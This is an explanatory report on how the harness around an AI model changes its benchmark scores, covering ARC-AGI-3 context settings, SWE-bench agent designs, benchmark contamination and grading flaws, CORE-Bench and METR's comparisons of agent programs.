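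Chat training may still be partly responsible, because it often rewards a complete reply to whatever the user has just written. Laban and colleagues cite a study of chat logs by Shaikh and others, in which people were 15 times more likely than models to ask follow-up questions. *Found in Conversation* reports that more training can teach a model to wait, which suggests that answering too early is at least partly a habit. Asking first isn't always practical, though, because many agents run with no user there to reply.

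Because the user is simulated, it is hard to say how large the problem is in practice. Laban and colleagues think their test underestimates it, because real users change their minds, misunderstand terms and give up. Huang and colleagues object that a single instruction split into pieces represents only a narrow range of conversations. In the real chats they studied, 36.4% of the later user messages made sense without the earlier messages. Such messages give a model less opportunity to get lost, although earlier replies can still distract it.

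The simulated user also starts with a complete instruction. Many people start without knowing exactly what they want, and even those who do know may leave something out. Laban and colleagues mention an experiment by Chang and others in which people were given a complete instruction to convey through a chat window, and they conveyed all of it only 34% of the time. Someone who starts with a vague idea may need to see a wrong first attempt to notice what is missing. For that person, the realistic alternative to a conversation is an incomplete single message, which the main test didn't include.

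## ARC-AGI-3: one model under two harnesses

When users gave an instruction in pieces, models often did better without their own earlier replies. A record of earlier moves is more useful to a model learning an unfamiliar game, because a rule it works out on the tenth move still holds on the hundredth. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests this kind of learning. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at best in one harness and 99.9% in another.

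### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a benchmark of 135 games, each played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors. The player can press one of five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that builds tests of machine intelligence, uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for its own competition.

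Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished at the first attempt. It then took roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed a level as the human baseline, h. A model that completes the level in a actions earns

S = min((h/a)², 1.15),

and a model that doesn't complete it earns nothing. Only moves count as actions, so a model can think for as long as it likes. The score for a game with n levels is

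(1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n),

with a cap that stops very efficient play on some levels from making up for unfinished ones.

A model that needs twice as many actions as people do to complete a level gets a quarter of the credit. ARC Prize stops a model at five times the human baseline, where completing the level would earn 4%. Later levels also count for more, so a model that completes only the first level of a six-level game, as efficiently as people do, scores 1/21, or about 5%. Forgetting therefore lowers a model's score substantially, because the model wastes moves rediscovering rules and may never reach the levels that count most.

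ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, but this doesn't mean that a typical person scores 100%. OpenAI estimates from the published records that the average human tester would score 48%.

### What the original harness threw away

ARC Prize deliberately used a plain harness, with no tools and a short system prompt. The prompt tells the model that it is playing a game, that it should try to win, and that its entire reply will carry over to the next turn.

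OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies two ways this harness discarded information from its models' earlier turns. GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's leading model at the time, reasons privately before it replies. The harness deleted that reasoning after every action and kept only the grids, the moves and the brief notes in the model's replies. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most 42 grids, and fewer if a move set off an animation of several grids. People need about 50 actions for the sixth level of one public game, vc33, so even a model that played as efficiently as they did could lose the start of the level from its history before reaching the end.

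OpenAI changed both settings. It ran the games through its Responses API, an interface that lets other programs call its models. Each request includes the ID of the previous response, which the API uses to restore the earlier private reasoning to the model's context. When the history grows too long, the API replaces it with a summary instead of cutting off the beginning.

The public game ar25 shows what this changes. The game mirrors movements across an axis, and in the second level the player can move the axis too. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 understood the mirrored movement by its fourth action and discovered the movable axis at action 227. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol made the same discoveries at the same points. Its context would then develop roughly as follows:

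| Point in the game | Original harness | Retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Action 4: the model works out the mirror rule | The move and a brief note stay, but the reasoning disappears | The move, the note and the reasoning all stay |
| Action 5 | The model has to work out the rule again from the grids | The model can read its own conclusion and plan from it |
| After about 40 actions | The oldest grids start to drop out | A summary replaces the long history and should include the mirror rule |
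| Action 227: the model discovers the movable axis | This reasoning disappears too, and the grids from the first level are long gone | The model can combine the new discovery with the rule in the summary |

The original harness carried over the model's whole reply, so the model could have preserved its conclusions by writing them there. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote little, probably because it was trained to think in private and keep its replies short. A bug in Anthropic's Claude Code caused a similar but unintended loss of reasoning in spring 2026.

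ARC Prize had earlier attributed the failures of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 to the models themselves. In the game ar25, for example, GPT-5.5 noticed the mirror effect but kept going back to other ideas, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong. A model that loses its reasoning after every move might well behave like this. Forgetting can't explain every failure, though. In ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character, and then carried a similar mistake into the second level. Remembering its reasoning wouldn't have corrected that belief and might have made it last longer.

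### The result for GPT-5.6 Sol

On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% in the original harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. With those settings, it also produced about a sixth as many output tokens, because it no longer had to reinterpret the game before each move. It completed all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

By the definition used so far, the original harness limited GPT-5.6 Sol, since the same weights scored higher in another harness with less generated text. Anyone could practice on the public games, but both runs used the same games, so familiarity is unlikely to explain the difference. OpenAI says both settings helped but gives a score only for the two together, so it is less clear how much each contributed.

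GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8% comes from the semi-private games, so only the rise from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games directly measures the effect of the change in settings. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 had just scored on the official leaderboard. That leaderboard never uses the public games, so the two models had played different games under different harnesses. If OpenAI's settings had also multiplied Sol's semi-private score by 2.9, it would have reached only about 22%. This is a rough guess, but it shows that the claim of a lead over Opus 5 was premature.

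ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as much easier than the semi-private ones, but ARC Prize's later testing policy describes them as harder. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones in the original harness, which fits the paper's description.

### GPT-6 Astra at six reasoning settings

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games in both kinds of harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the common one the Standard harness. This harness carries forward only what the model writes in its replies. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model developer's features for managing context, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction. The last column below gives the difference between the two scores in percentage points.

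| Reasoning setting | Standard score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter score | Provider Adapter cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
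| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

The Provider Adapter gave a higher score for less money at every setting. When Astra solved a game in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. More reasoning also mostly lowered the total cost, probably because a model that thinks longer needs fewer moves and so fewer requests. Even the cheapest run cost about $315 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game before bonuses.

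ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so the 1.3-point difference between the high and max settings in the Provider Adapter could easily be chance. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that a draft of OpenAI's announcement gave Astra's score as 98.6%, lower than in the published version. The draft figure matches the run at the max setting, so OpenAI may have switched to the run with the best score.

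The most surprising scores came with reasoning set to none, where the adapter still raised the score by 61.5 points. If that setting turns private reasoning off completely, the adapter had none to retain, so compaction or some other feature of the adapter must account for the gain. In the Standard harness, Astra also scored twice as high with reasoning set to none as with it set to low. ARC Prize doesn't explain this difference, but a model that can't reason privately may do more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps.

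Astra's notes in the Standard harness show how much this can help. Astra invented a shorthand for each game. In s5i5, one note reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which lists three planned changes to the game's colored mechanisms in order. Another note records where to click to operate each mechanism. Astra could carry out such a plan over several moves without access to the reasoning behind it.

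Many reports of the launch compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. As TNW points out, those scores come from different harnesses, and the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. Changing the model therefore raised the score by about 55 points in the Standard harness. Some of that improvement may come from better notes rather than a better understanding of the games. A Provider Adapter score for GPT-5.6 Sol on the semi-private games would help to separate these two effects.

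The adapter mainly preserves what the model has seen and produced. It doesn't supply rules, strategies or tools for calculation. The comparison of harnesses is therefore strong evidence that Astra's weights could already solve nearly all of these games, provided the model had an adequate record of its own play. With the adapter and the max setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

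The comparison doesn't show how Astra acquired this ability. ARC Prize believes developers' models had learned a lot about its two earlier benchmarks during training. Google's Gemini 3, for instance, used the correct color code for those puzzles even though the prompt didn't mention it. The semi-private games should prevent a model from memorizing solutions, but a developer could still train on thousands of similar games. That would probably raise Astra's scores in both harnesses, so the difference between them wouldn't reveal it. ARC Prize also says the result isn't proof of artificial general intelligence (AGI), because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

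### PRO-LONG and tools the model writes itself

A summary can leave out a detail that turns out to matter a hundred moves later. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a harness that keeps a full log, adding the move, the model's plan, the current score and the resulting grid to a text file after every action. Some of these logs ran to over 320,000 lines, far too long for the model to read at once. But the model works in a coding agent, a harness with access to files and a command line, so it can search the log or write Python programs to analyse it.

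Fox and colleagues measured the value of the log by running the same coding agent with and without it on the public games, with a limit of 500 actions per game. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 41.2% with the log and 24.0% without it. Across three models, the log added 15.7 to 21.0 percentage points. The agent could run code and keep its own notes in both versions, so the gain comes from the log's complete record.

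The log was much less useful to a model with few tools. The table shows GPT-5.5's scores with the log as the researchers added tools one at a time:

| Tools available | Score |
|---|---|
| Reading files | 23.1% |
| Also searching them for patterns | 27.2% |
| Also running Python | 38.3% |
| Also writing and editing files | 41.2% |

When the model could only read the log, it did no better than the full coding agent did without one. To do better, it needed to be able to compute with the log as well as read it.

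The benefit also depends on the game. In cd82, the current grid shows most of what the player needs to know, and GPT-5.5 did well with or without the log. In m0r0, the player moves two blocks at once through a maze. With the log, GPT-5.5 wrote its own simulation of the game, searched it for routes of more than 50 moves, and scored 100% in all five runs. It averaged 34.2% without the log.

A complete log also makes the size of the context window less important. When Fox and colleagues had the harness compact GPT-5.5's context at 64,000 tokens instead of 244,000, the agent with the log scored 44.3% instead of 41.2%, a difference within the margin of error. The same change lowered the score of the agent without a log.

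ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG. In tu93, a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way around. It later added programs for combat, for predicting patrol movements, and for checking its predictions against the game. ARC Prize doesn't give a score for this setup and treats the result as the joint work of the model and its tools, since the human testers had no way to run code. Astra wrote the programs, but a computer ran the searches. PRO-LONG is therefore weaker evidence than the Provider Adapter about what the model can do unaided, though it is probably a better guide to what a programmer could get from it.

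### What counts as a fair test

ARC Prize built its official leaderboard to show how well a model copes with problems that nobody prepared it for. People who know the games can put their own knowledge into a harness, and the score then partly measures those people's intelligence. ARC Prize saw signs of this in an early test of a harness from the Duke University team that later made PRO-LONG. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game, tr87, but left it at 0.0% on another, bp35. ARC Prize also argues that a common interface makes companies' models comparable, and that a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down.

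OpenAI argues that a test should use the settings its models were trained with and its customers get. ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, both retain reasoning and use compaction, so in OpenAI's view a harness without those features doesn't test the products the company sells.

ARC Prize's worry about tailored harnesses hardly applies to these two settings. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted this in a reply reported by The Decoder. He ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark, but said general settings open to every customer are fair. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", which he considers acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and costs.

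Even PRO-LONG is less specialised than ARC Prize's objection suggests. Fox and colleagues also tried it on NetHack, a long dungeon game. GPT-5.6 played series of five consecutive games, each scored by how likely a human player would be to win from the same point. The best score in each series averaged 24.5% with a log carried over between games and 13.5% without one.

A common interface can favor some models over others. When a harness deletes private reasoning, a model that explains its thinking in its replies loses little, but one that keeps its replies short may lose nearly all of its thinking. The comparison with people also supports OpenAI's position. ARC Prize says it tries to give people and models the same test, but its human testers could remember their plans from one move to the next. But the Standard harness does hold constant the software that manages context. If every company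 chose its own settings, a higher score might reflect better software rather than a better model.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the Provider Adapter as inaccessible to rival developers, while TNW says that any developer can use its features. Any customer can turn them on for OpenAI's models, but a rival would need its own version to get the same benefit for a different model. Nvidia has shown that a new harness can also help other companies' models. According to TNW, Nvidia's harness took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to completing every level.

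Both organisations have something at stake. OpenAI published its experiment just after Opus 5 had set a record, and used the post to recommend its newer API over its older one. It then featured the 99.9% in its launch of Astra. ARC Prize's influence depends on people trusting its scores and considering its benchmarks hard enough to be worth running. It also accepts donations from AI companies, though it says these don't affect its testing. Its president, Greg Kamradt, praised Astra in OpenAI's launch announcement, but ARC Prize published the lower score on the same day.

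ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses under separate labels. The Provider Adapter score is more relevant to someone who will use Astra through OpenAI's API, while the Standard score is more useful for judging whether a model can manage its own notes. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, so the score barely distinguishes the strongest models. Smaller models still score far lower, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81%.

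## Tool access in software repair: special commands, fixed procedures and a plain shell

The two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses differed mainly in how much of its own play a model could remember. In programming tests, harnesses also differ in what they let a model do, from writing a single reply to running any command on a computer. The best-known of these tests, SWE-bench, has 2,294 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the project's code and a user's report of the problem, and has to produce a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. A separate program then applies the patch and runs tests that the model hasn't seen. Researchers often use a smaller set, either SWE-bench Lite, with 300 problems, or SWE-bench Verified, with 500 that human reviewers checked.

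### From writing a patch to testing one

A model that can only reply in text may write a command to run a test, but nothing executes it. If the model then writes "all tests pass", it is only predicting the test's output.

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) measured how tool access affected GPT-4 Turbo's performance on SWE-bench Lite. The model fixed 2.7% of the problems when it was given files chosen by a search program and asked for a patch. It fixed 11.0% when it could run commands in a Linux shell, and 18.0% when it used SWE-agent, a harness with commands designed for language models. The rise from 2.7% to 11.0% combines two benefits, since a model with a shell can look for other files as well as run code.

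Yang and colleagues show one of SWE-agent's edits to SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. The steps around that edit below follow the usual course of a run:

1. The harness gives the model the problem report, a description of the commands and an example of a finished repair.
2. The model writes a short script that should reproduce the fault. The harness runs it and returns the error message.
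3. The model searches the project for a term from the report, and the harness lists the files that contain it.
4. The model opens diophantine.py, which has 3,093 lines. The harness shows at most 100 of them at a time, with line numbers.
5. The model writes that the code should check whether all the powers in an equation are the same, then gives a command that replaces lines 404 to 407.
6. The harness checks the new code for syntax errors. If it finds one, it discards the edit and shows the model what went wrong. Otherwise, it displays the changed lines.
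7. The model runs its script again. If the error is still there, it goes back to searching or editing, and if not, it submits the patch.

A text-only model has to write the edit without the error message from step 2, and it never learns the result of step 7.

### Commands built for a language model

Yang and colleagues removed or changed parts of SWE-agent one at a time. These are GPT-4 Turbo's scores on the Lite problems:

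| Change to SWE-agent | Problems fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| No example repair in the prompt | 16.3% |
| No special search commands | 15.7% |
| No syntax check on edits | 15.0% |
| All earlier output kept, not only the last five results | 15.0% |
| File viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| File viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |

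Showing search results one at a time, as programmers' editors do, worked worse than providing no search commands. A person skips matches that look irrelevant, but GPT-4 Turbo tended to step through every one, sometimes until it used up its budget or context window.

Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. A score of 18.0% is 54 problems out of 300, with a standard error of about 2.2 points, and a 3-point drop is nine problems. Without the edit command, the model solved 23 fewer problems, which is harder to attribute to chance. It had to rewrite whole files or use shell utilities that don't confirm what they changed.

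Yang and colleagues credit their interface with a gain of 10.7 points over the plain shell, but in that comparison only SWE-agent had an example repair in its prompt. The gain is 7.0 points when both have the example and 9.0 when neither does.

Even with special commands, GPT-4 Turbo often had trouble editing files. In just over half of the runs on the full benchmark, the harness rejected at least one edit. An attempt to edit eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but after one failed edit the chance fell to 57.2%. Still, when Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the failed Lite runs by cause, it attributed 23.4% to repeated failed edits and 52.0% to patches that didn't solve the problem or solved it too narrowly. Better commands could probably have prevented many of the editing failures, but fewer of the failures caused by inadequate patches.

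### A procedure that leaves the model no choice of steps

In *Agentless*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) questioned whether models should choose their own steps. They argued that models at the time were easily confused when they had many possible actions and were poor at noticing their own mistakes, so one wrong step could spoil the rest of a run. Their program, also called Agentless, takes GPT-4o through the same stages for every problem.

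Agentless first shows the model the project's file names and asks which files look suspicious. It combines the answer with the results of a text search and keeps three files. The model then sees only the names of the classes and functions in those files and chooses which ones to examine. From their full code, it picks the places to edit. Agentless has the model make this last choice four times and write ten patches each time, which gives 40 candidates.

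To choose among candidate patches, Agentless has the model write tests that should reproduce the fault, then runs the tests itself. It keeps the patches that break the fewest existing features and, if possible, pass the new tests. It then selects the most common of the remaining patches.

With GPT-4o, Agentless fixed 38.8% of the Verified problems, compared with 23.2% for SWE-agent. On Lite, it fixed 32.0% at an average cost of $0.70, while SWE-agent fixed 18.3% at $2.53. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* gives GPT-4o with Agentless a lower score, 33.2%, probably because OpenAI used an earlier version. That score is still 10 points above SWE-agent's.

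Despite its name, Agentless doesn't do without tools. It moves the decision about when to run a test from the model to the program. Xia and colleagues also measured what the tests contributed on Lite:

| How Agentless chooses a patch | Problems fixed |
|---|---|
| The most common patch, with no tests run | 25.7% |
| Also using the project's existing tests | 27.0% |
| Also using tests written by the model | 32.0% |

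Agentless did better than SWE-agent even without running any tests, although SWE-agent let GPT-4o run as many tests as its budget allowed. GPT-4o seems to have lost more by choosing its own steps than it gained by seeing test results.

Agentless has an advantage because it chooses among many attempts, while SWE-agent submits one. For 42% of the Lite problems, at least one of the 40 patches Agentless generated per problem was right. But with only four patches per problem, Agentless fixed 80 of the 300, or 26.7%, so the number of attempts doesn't explain its whole lead over SWE-agent. Since Agentless also cost less, SWE-agent limited GPT-4o in the sense defined at the start.

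Because Agentless follows a fixed procedure, it can't go back and look for the right file if that file isn't among the first three. Several commercial agents that could search freely did better on problems whose reports gave no clue to the location. The model's tests were also unreliable. Agentless produced a usable test for 213 of the 300 problems, but the developers' own fix passed only 94 of them.

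### Why a plain shell became enough

The SWE-agent team later built a much simpler harness, mini-SWE-agent. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) describes a central loop of about 100 lines. According to mini-SWE-agent's documentation on PyPI, the model's only tool is bash, the usual Linux shell. Each command starts afresh, according to the copy of the documentation in CERN's *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*, so changing folders in one step has no effect on the next. The model has to search and edit with the ordinary shell utilities that GPT-4 Turbo had struggled with.

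In July 2025, the SWE-bench team announced a score of 65% on Verified with this design. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 76.8% (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). The official chart didn't print percentages, so Willison had Claude add them from the chart's data. Vals AI, a company that tests models, got 76.4% for the same model and harness in its own runs (*SWE-bench Verified*).

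More elaborate harnesses didn't do much better with Claude Opus 4.5. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified*, a collection of published results, lists 77.1% for AgentSPEX, 76.2% for mini-SWE-agent and 74.6% for Live-SWE-agent. Live-SWE-agent starts with little more than a shell and, according to its developers, has the model write its own tools as it works. The highest figure for Claude Opus 4.5 is 80.9%, in another collection, Codesota's *SWE-bench Verified (Agentic)*. A fuller harness therefore changed the score by between −2 and +4 points, while Agentless and SWE-agent were 15.6 points apart.

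The company Verdent ran a more direct test, with one model and one harness. Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* describes removing all the advanced tools from its coding agent, leaving Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a shell and basic commands to read, write and edit files. The score changed very little. Verdent sells the agent with the advanced tools, so this result goes against its commercial interest. In the Vals AI runs, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored higher in mini-SWE-agent than in their own developers' programs, Claude Code and Codex.

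The most likely explanation is that newer models do for themselves what earlier harnesses did for them. A model that checks a file after editing it has less need for an automatic display, and one that limits its own searches doesn't need a command to limit them. Guo and colleagues describe a shift from designing prompts to designing workflows, then whole harnesses, and then to training the models themselves for agent work. A model trained this way has probably used a shell many times, whereas SWE-agent's commands would be new to it. Testers can also choose tools that are already widely used. For *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI gives models the tools associated with the two leading APIs for code models, which other developers often adopt.

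These scores can't prove that training was the cause. They don't include GPT-4o in mini-SWE-agent or Claude Opus 4.5 in Agentless, and those results would show more directly whether the best design changed with the model.

Small models still need much more help. In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) tested harnesses on models that can run on a laptop. A Gemma model with about 2 billion weights scored 0.821 out of 1 in their own harness, also called Mingbird, and 0.271 in the best of three others. The model often gave up within two minutes although it had at least ninety. Mingbird checks the files before it accepts a job as finished. In a separate experiment, turning off five of its six checks on finished work lowered the score by 0.152 points, and giving the model the same instruction in words didn't close the gap. Wang and Huang designed both the harness and the tasks used to compare it with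 the others, so its lead may be smaller on other tasks. This is less of a concern for the experiment on checks, which compared two versions of the same harness on tasks that had played no part in its design.

### Constraints on the form of an answer

All of these harnesses need model output that a program can read. In SWE-agent, the model must write a thought followed by a command, and must try again if it gets the format wrong. In Agentless, the model writes the original lines and their replacement, which is shorter and less error-prone than rewriting the whole file. Some programs require the entire answer to follow a schema, a fixed set of fields in a data format such as JSON.

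In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam and others reported that format restrictions made models reason worse, and that stricter formats generally did more damage. Will Kurt of .txt, a company that develops software for constrained output, disputed this the same year in *Say What You Mean*. He argued that the prompts for the restricted answers had been worse. When he reran three of the tests on a small Llama model with better prompts, the restricted answers scored slightly higher than the unrestricted ones. His company had an interest in that result, but his objection is sound because a test of format has to keep the rest of the prompt the same.

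The order of the fields can also matter. If a schema puts "answer" before "reasoning", the model must answer before it reasons, and the reasoning can't change the answer. Reversing the two fields lets the model reason first within the same format. A harness can also leave the reasoning free and restrict only the action, as SWE-agent does by prompting for a thought first. Models that reason privately before they reply can work out an answer first even if the visible reply must follow a schema, so the 2024 results may not apply to them.

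Newer evidence on agents is indirect. The first version of mini-SWE-agent extracts commands from ordinary text, while the second uses tool calls. The SWE-bench team warns that results from the two aren't necessarily comparable. The team also stopped setting the temperature to 0 in the second version, so a difference in scores couldn't be attributed to the format alone. Models have scored above 95% in mini-SWE-agent, so its output format probably doesn't badly hinder the strongest ones. Small models can have trouble producing a tool call at all. In 21 of 72 runs with one of the harnesses that Wang and Huang tested, the model never called a tool. A stricter format might help such a model act, even if it made the model's reasoning somewhat worse.

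### How much a few points are worth

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It examined the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that models had trained on some of the problems and their solutions. According to a summary in Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026), 35.5% of the examined problems required specific function names that the prompt didn't mention.

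These figures make the latest scores look suspicious. OpenAI's percentages amount to about 82 flawed problems out of 500. According to Vals AI, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.0% in mini-SWE-agent by September 2026, failing only 15 problems. Unless Vals AI used corrected tests, the model passed at least 67 of the flawed ones. It may have inferred some missing details from the surrounding code, but it could also have remembered some solutions from training.

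Other tests are too lenient. *UTBoost* (2025) reports 169 wrong patches that the original tests had accepted on Verified, and correcting for them changed the rank of 24.4% of the leaderboard's entries. Developers have also left out problems that wouldn't run on their systems. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5's published score covers only 477 of the 500 problems. A model that solves 75% of 477 problems could score from 71.5% to 76.2% on the full set.

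Rankings can change even when the harness stays the same. With mini-SWE-agent, Claude Opus 4.5 beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 1.2 points in the official runs that Willison describes, but Claude Opus 4.6 led by 1.8 points in the Vals AI runs.

Contamination may also make harnesses look less important than they are. A model that remembers a fix doesn't need good search commands to find the fault, so it will do nearly as well with a plain shell. Reviewers thought that 455 of the 500 problems would each take a programmer no more than an hour to fix, which makes Verified a poor test of harness features meant for long jobs. Verdent claims its advanced tools help in real engineering work, though it has a commercial reason to think so.

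With GPT-4o, Agentless solved 78 more problems than SWE-agent, a lead of 15.6 points. Faulty tests and memorised solutions are unlikely to explain a gap that large, since the weights and the problems were the same in both harnesses. Claude Opus 4.5's highest listed score, 80.9%, is about 4 points above its 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent. That difference is about 20 problems, too few to show that a more elaborate harness was better.

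## The same model in different agent programs

On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well with a plain shell as in more elaborate agent programs. Its score on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, nearly doubled when it ran in a different program. AI companies now offer their models with their own agent programs, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, so anyone testing or buying a model needs to know how often the choice of program matters this much.

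### A score that rose from 42% to 95%

In CORE-Bench Hard, the agent gets the code from a scientific paper and has to install the software the code needs, run the code, and answer questions about the results. The test is part of a Princeton University project that compares many models in common harnesses. The project's harness for this test, CORE-Agent, works with models from any company.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench when run in CORE-Agent. When Nicholas Carlini ran it in Claude Code, it scored 78%. He found errors in the grading, and correcting them raised the score to 95%. The organisers declared the benchmark solved on 3 December 2025 in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

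Changing the harness accounts for 36 points of the rise, and correcting the grading accounts for 17. On the official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, the model solved 35 of 45 tasks in Claude Code and 19 in CORE-Agent. The Claude Code run cost $87, while running the same model in CORE-Agent cost at least $153. CORE-Agent therefore limited the model in the sense defined at the start.

The grading errors came partly from a statistical rule. The organisers had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval around their own results. The usual formula for such an interval is

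x̄ ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n),

where x̄ is the average result, s the standard deviation and n the number of runs. For three runs t is about 4.3, so the interval reaches about five standard deviations each way. That is generous when results vary. But if all three runs give exactly the same number, s is 0 and the interval shrinks to a single point, so an answer that differs in the last decimal place counts as wrong. Some other questions were vague, and the grader rejected valid readings of them. The organisers accepted Opus 4.5's answers to eight tasks after checking them by hand, and dropped another task because its data had disappeared from the web.

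The split between harness and grading is only approximate, because the leaderboard gives a corrected score only for the Claude Code run. If Opus 4.5 had also been right on all eight of those tasks in CORE-Agent, its corrected score there would be about 61%, still 34 points lower than in Claude Code.

Other Claude models responded differently to the same change:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change |
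|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% | +35.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 62.2% | +17.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 46.7% | +13.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% | −8.9 |

Each score comes from one run, with the original grading. Opus 4.1's loss of four tasks could be chance, but Opus 4.5's gain of 16 almost certainly isn't.

The organisers suggest that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. Neither explanation accounts for Sonnet 4's improvement after the switch to Claude Code, since it came out before the 4.5 models and was the weakest of the four in CORE-Agent.

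### No clear gain on METR's tasks

In February 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared Claude Code and Codex with its own harnesses and found no significant gain in models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR normally uses two harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a plain loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Triframe adds several steps before each action. One copy of the model gives advice, others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The harness then carries out only the top-rated action. Codex is also a simple loop, with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code lets the main agent start helpers that search the code or plan the next steps. Codex and Claude Code both come with much longer prompts than METR's harnesses,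 including advice to keep a to-do list.

METR compared Claude Code with ReAct for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe for GPT-5. Preliminary measurements suggest that, of METR's two harnesses, ReAct was better for Opus 4.5 and Triframe was better for GPT-5, so the companies' programs were compared with fairly strong alternatives.

METR used a bootstrap to check whether the differences could be due to chance. A computer draws a new set of results at random from the real ones, with repeats allowed, so results A, B, C, D and E might become A, A, C, E and E. It calculates both time horizons from that sample, records which harness is ahead, and repeats the process many times. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is almost even. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which leans toward Triframe, but researchers usually want a figure below 2.5% or above 97.5% before they call a difference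 significant.

These percentages show how consistently one harness was ahead, not by how much. A test like this might not clearly show a moderate gain.

A complicated harness might also do badly because it runs out of tokens. METR had given Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens and GPT-5 16 million. It plotted each agent's score at different levels of token use, counting runs that needed more tokens to finish as failures. If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, a larger budget might help. The curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code hadn't clearly leveled off, so METR repeated the test with 32 million tokens, but the time horizon barely changed.

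METR had to adapt both programs to its testing system and calls the adapted versions rough. It thinks extra instructions not to give up early could make the agents moderately better. It also tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, a variant that might suit Codex better. METR doubts that the variant would more than double the time horizon, but a smaller gain could still be substantial.

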